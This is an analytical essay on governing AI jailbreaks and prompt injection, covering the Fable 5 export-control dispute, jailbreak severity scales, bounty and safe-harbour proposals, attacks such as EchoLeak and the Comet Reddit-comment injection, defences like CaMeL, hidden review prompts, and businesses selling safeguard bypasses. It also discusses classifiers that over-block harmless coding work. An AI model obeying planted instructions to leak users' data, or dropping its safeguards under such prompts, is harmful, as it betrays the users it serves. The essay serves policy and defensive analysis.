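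Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States can count as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Willison, whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

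On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Conduct rules played almost no part in these events. Anthropic has not publicly accused Amazon of breaking its rule against bypassing guardrails. Suspending Amazon's accounts would not have addressed the government's worry about what other people could do with the same technique.

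### Conflicting accounts of the bypass

On the night of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30, saying that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

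Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only let through requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution.

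Officials described something much more serious. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. A senior official quoted in the article blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

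Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. If so, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the controls.

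In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. None of these official accounts gives enough technical detail for an outsider to compare it with Anthropic's tests.

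The most useful independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. Anthropic showed her the research report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

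Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report. According to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, Anthropic was not paying her, although it chose whom to show the report to. About 80 other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris says they had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what Amazon found.

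Part of the disagreement may be about terminology. To check that a repair works, a programmer often has to run code that triggers the original flaw. A defender would call that code a test, while an official worried about cyberattacks might call it an exploit.

Anthropic's comparison with other models also doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same technique on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The researchers worked with flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find those too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but the government might reasonably have wanted to see it tried on harder code.

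### The cost of the fix

Moussouris predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. After the model returned, Moussouris still complained about guardrails that "shoot down defenders".

A software company can usually fix a flaw without affecting customers who never used the faulty feature. A jailbreak that looks like ordinary work is harder to fix, because the provider has to block some ordinary work along with it. If the provider widens the block after each report, it will stop more of the ordinary work of programmers and security staff, even when the reported technique was nearly harmless.

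Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agrees they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's assessment is known only through Anthropic's account. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Customers therefore had little independent evidence on whether the original safeguards had failed or the new ones were better.

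Critics also questioned the government's use of export law. Experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. They doubted that it applied, because people use these models remotely and export regulations do not control remote access. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner accepted that restrictions on AI exports might sometimes be justified, but called for a transparent process with consistent standards.

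### When is a model jailbroken?

A separate dispute had begun shortly after the launch, when a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company argued that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, whereas Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. The classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal does not disable them. Anthropic added that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers,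 and that the rest contained general information that was already public.

Anthropic may well be right that nobody got dangerous help from these answers. But it uses "jailbreak" more broadly elsewhere. Its usage policy seems to ban even failed attempts, and in its June 30 post it counts techniques that reach only into the safety margin as minor jailbreaks. Pliny could therefore have broken the rule against jailbreaking even though Anthropic doesn't think the model was jailbroken.

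Providers have reasons to define "jailbreak" more broadly in conduct rules than in public statements about safety. A conduct rule has to cover failed attempts if the provider is to act before someone gets hurt, while a safety statement should concern what attackers can actually obtain. This becomes a problem when a provider uses the broad definition to punish people and the narrow one to reassure them, without saying which it is using.

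0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, keeps a catalogue of techniques and tries them on each new model. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the true number for that model may be higher. The drop suggests that the safeguards had improved a great deal, but the counts don't measure how much an attacker would gain from any of the 11.

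In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used another standard. It tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful goals and accepted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Requiring agreement makes it less likely that one judge's mistake will inflate the count. But the judges assess whether an answer is harmful, not whether a criminal could have got it more easily elsewhere.

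Accurate accounts of the same test results can sound alarming or reassuring. On June 12, Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own model card reports a successful attack by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's testers jailbroke the model in single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days. The two statements can both be true if the institute's jailbreak was not universal.

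### A scale for severity

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Providers will therefore keep receiving jailbreak reports, and one that receives many needs a way to decide which are urgent.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

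| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or tasks |
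| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Assessors score capability gain first. If it is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a level.

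Assessors may raise that level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: a single output is severe in itself, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software; the provider can't fix the jailbreak soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

An assessor can raise a jailbreak's level when adding its scores understates the danger. Suppose a technique works on only one target, takes an expert weeks to use, and remains secret, but exposes an unknown flaw in software that runs thousands of hospitals. Three of its four scores would be low, so its total could be modest, but the assessor could still treat it as critical because of that flaw.

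The ban on lowering a level is harder to justify on technical grounds, since a formula can also overstate a danger. It makes more sense as a limit on Anthropic, which assesses jailbreaks of its own product and would often benefit from a lower rating. The ban stops the company from calculating an embarrassing level and then lowering it, although Anthropic still chooses the four scores that determine the calculated level.

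*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example that anyone could find in a tutorial gets CJS-0.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how a jailbreak's rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a critical flaw in Log4j, a program that many other programs use to record events.

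If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, capability gain would have been above zero, and the assessor would have gone on to score the other three axes. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, capability gain is zero because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The assessor then stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

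This is a sensible way to measure danger, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that gives them what a free scanner would. But it makes each rating temporary. A technique that deserved a high rating in June might deserve a lower one in December because another company had released a capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the company whose model was jailbroken had fixed nothing.

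The scale is also a poor basis for penalizing users. Two people might use the same technique with the same intention six months apart, and only the first jailbreak would be rated serious. A provider deciding whether to close an account would do better to consider what the user was trying to obtain and how hard they tried. The severity level is more useful for deciding how urgently to repair the safeguard.

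If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the scale would probably have rated the workaround CJS-0, because eight other models could produce the same exploit. If the workaround really opened the full abilities of Mythos, as Fox Business reported, it would have rated high on both capability gain and breadth. The scale would not have settled that dispute by itself, but it would have given both sides a question they could test by trying other models on the same code and some harder code and comparing the results.

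### Who should do the scoring?

CNAS proposes a different set of four axes. Its "universality" is close to Anthropic's breadth, "unlocks" to capability gain, and "diffusion" to discoverability. The fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Anthropic has no separate axis for this, though it matters for hacking, where an attack usually takes many steps.

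The larger difference is that CAISI and the NSA would decide. CNAS wants them to take in reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from several companies, assess its severity, coordinate the response and authorise public disclosure. The government would then have a settled procedure to follow when a chief executive calls about a jailbreak. Companies and researchers might not trust the result, though, because in June the NSA's view helped to convince officials and outside experts could not examine it.

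Resilient Cyber makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's scale, arguing that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. The newsletter would prefer an owner such as OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of that OWASP project, so he isn't a neutral judge of who should own the scale, but the companies' conflict of interest is real.

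He also objects that the draft doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak might make a shop's help-desk chatbot write something rude, or make an agent with access to a company's servers delete the company's data. Software security's standard severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), similarly rates a flaw without considering whether attackers are using it or how important the affected machine is. Resilient Cyber reports that the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on that score.

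### What protects the person who reports?

The safest way to test a safeguard is to get the provider's permission first, as governments often have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how invited government testers found universal jailbreaks in earlier safeguards, and how the company used those findings to improve them. Some of the attacks were tailored to Anthropic's defences, and an outsider using an ordinary account might have lost that account long before completing them.

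Bounty programmes extend permission to more people. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where companies receive reports of security flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The programme covers potential cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic treats fraud as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, so someone studying whether the model helps with fraud would seem to need separate permission.

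Bounty programs also need a rule for which submissions to accept, which raises the problem of definition again. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes automated tests that look for the expected elements of a harmful answer, and the company accepts bounty submissions that score at least 70%. Researchers know in advance what counts because the threshold is fixed, but it may also reward answers that contain the right elements and would not work in practice.

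A researcher who finds a jailbreak outside any programme has less protection, because the terms of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make no exception for unauthorised testing. OpenAI's terms also require the company to review and approve national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found that the terms gave researchers no link for requesting approval. They warn that security researchers with military or government funding may have to avoid OpenAI's models.

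Permission to test may not include permission to publish. Anthropic's scale gives a technique the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and CNAS would let the government decide what to disclose. Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous technique still works. But if secrecy continues after the flaw is repaired, the public has to rely on the provider's description of what went wrong, as it largely did with the Amazon report.

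### Would an exemption help abusers?

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms, modelled on the licences that let universities use commercial software and data. It would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, as long as the researchers had appropriate ethical oversight. Such an exemption is a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise people who follow stated conditions.

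Their argument that the current terms discourage research is plausible, but they base it on reading the terms. They did not interview researchers, and they acknowledge that doing so would help confirm their conclusions. Pliny, 0DIN and many others test jailbreaks openly, so the bans don't deter everyone. The bans may do more to deter cautious people and institutions, such as a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account, or a university whose lawyers read the terms.

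Researchers can avoid the problem by studying open models on their own machines. That research is valuable, but it can't show how well a provider's private classifiers work. If researchers studied only open models, the provider would remain the main source of evidence about its own safeguards, which independent research is supposed to change.

Providers reasonably worry about exemptions because a criminal caught using a jailbreak can claim to be a researcher, just as one can claim to have permission to attack a server. Requiring approval from an ethics committee would make the claim easier to check, but it would exclude many independent testers, who have no committee to ask.

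This worry applies much more to access than to penalties. If a provider switched off its classifiers for anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would certainly say they were too. Under a safe harbour, the provider could still use its classifiers to block every dangerous request from a researcher, but promise not to close the account or sue if the researcher got through and reported it. An impostor would then get no extra help from the model.

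A provider could also base the exemption on what testers do rather than who they are. It could require them to avoid using real victims' systems, stop once they have shown the technique works, report it promptly, and keep it private for a fixed period while the provider repairs the safeguard. Software companies have long made similar arrangements with people who find flaws in their products. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far these methods can apply to AI safeguards.

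Requiring quick reporting is a useful condition because it is little trouble for an honest tester, while a criminal who reports a reliable jailbreak would lose the use of it. Some criminals would still try to use the exemption by reporting only after a warning, or by reporting one technique while keeping a better one. The provider could deal with late reports by protecting only those that arrive before it contacts the user. Partial reporting is harder to prevent, but the provider would at least learn about one weakness it could repair.

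## Can conduct rules stop instructions hidden in web pages and files?

Bans and safe harbours both depend on the attacker having some agreement with the provider. An outsider can plant an indirect prompt injection without one, because he never has to use the provider's service.

### What happens to one email

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent that can read and send her email to go through her inbox and answer routine messages. An outsider sends her an email with a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices to another address. If the attack works, the agent reads the email, finds the invoices and forwards them. The mail system treats the forwarded email as an ordinary message from a user who has logged in properly.

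The bookkeeper has accepted the provider's terms and hasn't broken them, while the outsider may never have accepted them. Even if he once opened an account, the provider's records link the attack only to her account, and suspending it would punish the victim.

An attacker doesn't need to target a particular user. Anthropic points out in its September system card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeys it.

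### Two demonstrated attacks

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider only had to send an employee an email to exploit it. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and leak the documents' contents, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

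Two months later, the browser company Brave described a similar weakness in Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent collected the user's email address and a one-time login code and sent them to the attacker, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. Brave published its findings after a later fix seemed to work, then discovered that this fix was incomplete too.

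Researchers carried out both attacks, which is good evidence that such attacks can work but not of how often criminals use them. In the Comet case, Reddit's terms could also bind the attacker, because anyone who posts on Reddit has accepted them. Reddit could delete the comment and ban its author, but it would have to find the hidden text first, and the author could post it again on their own website.

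### Does computer-crime law reach the outsider?

Criminal law applies whether or not the outsider has accepted anyone's terms. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function intending to gain access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. This fits the attack on the bookkeeper well, since the Act doesn't require the outsider to operate her computer himself.

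The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits less naturally. Its best-known offences involve accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The bookkeeper had authorised the agent that opened the invoices, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the outsider gained access through the agent. The Act also covers people who knowingly transmit a command and so intentionally damage a computer, which would suit an instruction to delete files better than one to copy them.

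Under either law, police would still have to find the attacker, who may live abroad and have left only a discarded email address.

### What the terms leave with the user

The bookkeeper may be responsible for the forwarded invoices under her own contract, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on agents make no exception for a stranger's instructions. Treude notes that Anthropic's terms warn in capital letters that people use the service and its "Actions" solely at their own risk. The bookkeeper asked the agent to read and answer mail, not to forward invoices, but the contract doesn't distinguish between the two.

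OpenAI's terms also tell users to evaluate output, with human review where appropriate. This is sensible advice for a draft on the screen, but reviewing an email after the agent has sent it is too late. Treude adds that products rarely display these duties at the point of use, so the bookkeeper might learn of them only after losing the invoices.

A responsibility clause could still be useful if it made people give agents fewer permissions. It is reasonable to expect that of an operator whose security staff decide what the agent can reach, but the bookkeeper can only choose among the settings the provider offers her.

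### How often injections succeed

The broadest recent comparison uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on one of these competitions, with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government testing bodies. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. An attacker's success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

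Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran it, and the Claude models were tested without their special protections against injection. A greater weakness is that the attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

It therefore also reports tests with attacks developed or refined against its models. The table gives results from its July card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1, all with extended reasoning switched on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

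| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, without and with injection safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 using a web browser | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 operating a computer's desktop | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 writing code | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 writing code, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |

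The browser result is impressive, given that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released only in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in the same test without safeguards. The Decoder titled its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the zero result applies only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on and with ten attempts per scenario.

The coding results are much worse, partly because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers these conditions easier for the attacker than real life, where an attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks being noticed with each new attempt.

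Another cause was one of Anthropic's own safeguards. Many of the coding tasks triggered the classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse, which rerouted them to the older Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered against the stronger attacker. A safeguard against misuse by users had therefore made honest users easier for outsiders to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the older model was no easier to attack.

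Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, the injection tests in OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to other services, and used only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

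P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail. If an agent resists 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts on one target are not independent, so the formula can greatly overstate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten, which is close, but 99% for 100. Further attempts add less and less because some situations resist nearly every attack and others are easy to break.

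Opus 5's browser test shows the same clustering. Attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, ten per scenario would have broken about 31% of the scenarios, but the attackers broke only 8.5%. Most users therefore face less risk than the average rate suggests, while a user whose task resembles one of the 11 broken scenarios faces much more, because attacks on those scenarios succeeded in roughly four attempts out of ten.

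Independence matters less when an attacker sends an email to a thousand inboxes. If 1% of the agents obey, he gets into ten inboxes on average, whether or not the successes cluster. At 0.1%, the average is one. Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5's browser use under its newest safeguards, and cautioned that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

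An attacker who needs many attempts might practise on his own agent before sending anything. If he practises on the provider's service, he has accepted its terms, and the provider can detect the practice and close his account. This is probably the best opportunity for a conduct rule to affect an outsider, but he can avoid it by practising elsewhere. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on newer ones. The table shows the results.

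### Defences that need nobody's good conduct

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will fix the flaw completely. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison with SQL injection misleads developers into expecting a similar fix.

He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its authority on an outsider's behalf. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI made a similar admission that month, saying that prompt injection may never be fully solved,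 according to The Decoder.

The simplest limit is on permissions. An agent that can read the bookkeeper's mail but not send any can't forward her invoices, even if an email contains instructions to do so. An agent is in danger of leaking data when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private information, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. But an agent that can't send mail also can't answer the bookkeeper's, which is what she wanted it to do.

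David C recommends a more flexible version that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an agent that has just read a stranger's email may not send mail from the bookkeeper's account, because the stranger may not do so. The Record reports that the idea's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

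Providers can instead require the user to confirm risky actions. The bookkeeper would probably refuse to email invoices to an unknown address if she read the request. But a user who is asked fifty times a day learns to click "yes", and if the agent asks only rarely, software has to decide which actions are risky. Anthropic has moved towards the second approach. Its coding agent, Claude Code, now uses "auto mode" by default, in which probes check incoming content for planted instructions and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. This interrupts people less than constant confirmation, and an attack has to get past both layers, but both are trained models that can make mistakes.

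### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't choose its actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL splits the work between two models and an ordinary program.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to send March's invoice to the address in Bob's last email. The first model receives only her request and writes a short program: find Bob's last email, extract the address, find the invoice, send it. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools and can't add a step. Ordinary software then runs this program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before sending anything, it checks a security policy, such as a rule that invoices may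 go only to existing customers.

An instruction hidden in Bob's email would not make the system forward every invoice, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. But a hidden instruction could still make the second model extract the wrong address, so the system also needs the policy.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The overall loss is modest, but some requests become difficult. If the bookkeeper says "do whatever my manager's email asks", for example, the plan depends on the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Somebody must also write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL also doesn't stop planted text from slanting a summary, since a false summary requires no forbidden action.

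Microsoft has developed a related design, FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as using information flow control, which tracks where data comes from and restricts where it may go. Like CaMeL's, its guarantees come from fixed rules in ordinary software, so repeated attacks don't weaken them. But the guarantees are only as good as the rules. If a policy lets the agent send invoices to anyone, a hidden instruction could still make it send them to an attacker.

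### Hidden instructions in peer review

Scientific conferences have had more success applying conduct rules to people who plant instructions. Some authors suspected that reviewers were giving papers to chatbots, so they added hidden text asking for a favourable review. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding such text in 17 preprints by authors from 14 institutions. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw a paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the hidden text as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI.

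ICML's organisers declared that hiding a prompt to obtain a good review was scientific misconduct. They had already forbidden reviewers to write reviews with language models, so a hidden prompt could work only on a reviewer who was also breaking the rules, but they didn't accept this as an excuse. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, went further. Under its 2026 policy, if a hidden prompt led a model to write a favourable review, the conference would treat the case as collusion and hold both the author and the reviewer accountable.

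These authors are much easier to govern than the stranger who emails the bookkeeper. They submit under their own names, agree to the conference's rules and want something the organisers can refuse. The organisers also receive the file before reviewers do and can search it for invisible text. An author who is caught may lose a year's work and some reputation, which is more than the email address the stranger would lose.

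ICML then used hidden instructions to enforce its own rules. For the 2026 conference, some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model include telltale phrases in its review, and people checked the reviews that contained those phrases. In March 2026 the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because an author had broken this agreement as a reviewer.

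By OWASP's definition, the organisers may have carried out prompt injections themselves, since the chatbots' developers had not intended their models to follow instructions in a conference paper. A rule against all hidden instructions would have prohibited the organisers' check as well as the cheating, whereas ICML's 2025 statement condemned prompts meant to obtain a favourable review. The check would have missed reviewers who rewrote the model's text carefully enough to remove the phrases.

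## Can the rules reach businesses built on bypassing safeguards?

Authors who planted instructions wanted something from ICML, so the conference could punish them. A business that sells ways around another company's safeguards also depends on other people, because it needs customers, a way to collect their money and usually access to somebody's model. Some of these businesses resell stolen access. Others build an app on a provider's model and write a system prompt that gets the model to drop its restrictions. Companies with ordinary products have also accused rivals of using prompt injection to extract their instructions.

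### Reselling stolen access

In *Malla* (2024), an early study of this market, Lin and colleagues searched underground marketplaces and forums using 145 keywords. They found 14 commercial services that offered language models for malicious purposes, such as writing harmful code, and obtained samples of nine. A count of public listings misses sellers who deal only with people they know, and a count this old is little evidence of how many services exist now. More recent lawsuits and prosecutions don't measure the whole market either, but they describe how individual businesses worked and what they earned.

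In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to businesses. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three tiers in the group, which it calls Storm-2139. Creators wrote tools, middlemen adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

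Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. One is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law fits this case better than it fits a hidden instruction in an email, because the defendants allegedly used stolen keys to enter Microsoft's computers. Two are under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for getting around technical protections and for supplying tools to do so. The other four are for racketeering, trespass, interference with customers' contracts, and false designation of origin. The last is based on hidden data in the images that named Microsoft as their source.

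Microsoft quotes its customer agreement and code of conduct at length, but it did not sue for breach of contract. This is probably because the customers whose keys the group stole had accepted those terms, but the group itself had not, at least for those accounts. Microsoft also sued three users who, as far as it could tell, had generated nothing that its terms prohibit. Its case against those three rests entirely on how they gained access, so it would be a weak precedent against someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account.

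In its copyright claims, Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work, and that the defendants bypassed the filters to reach parts of its software they would otherwise have been denied. If a court accepted this in a final judgment, ordinary jailbreakers might also be liable, at $200 to $2,500 per act. For the 2,500 acts that Microsoft alleges, damages on each of its two copyright claims would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million. An obvious objection is that a content filter controls what a model produces, not who may use the software.

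### What the seizure achieved

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation before the company had publicly identified anyone. News of the order came out on January 10, 2025, about three weeks after the suit began, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). On February 27, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

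The suit has no reported final outcome. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure of the group's domains but no judgment or arrest. It also records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two cases involving services that sold password-stealing tools.

Microsoft presents the group's reaction as a sign of deterrence. Members blamed one another, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. This is good evidence that the suit alarmed them, but not that they stopped. An earlier case better shows what a seizure can do. Microsoft reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it seized the infrastructure of a group in Vietnam that had sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts.

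### Apps that switch off a model's restrictions

An operator that buys access openly has a contract with the provider, which can close its account. But the heaviest penalties for such apps so far have come from Chinese criminal courts, which applied obscenity law rather than a provider's terms.

Alien Chat was a companion app from Shanghai that connected its users to an overseas language model. The *Yangtse Evening Post*'s report on the appeal ruling (2026) quotes the first court's finding that the developers wrote and modified system prompts to overcome the model's moral limits, which let it keep producing obscene content. They also promoted the app with rankings of popular characters and rewards for their creators. The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid 3.63 million yuan (roughly $500,000) in total. Examiners reviewed 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying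 users and classed 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the users.

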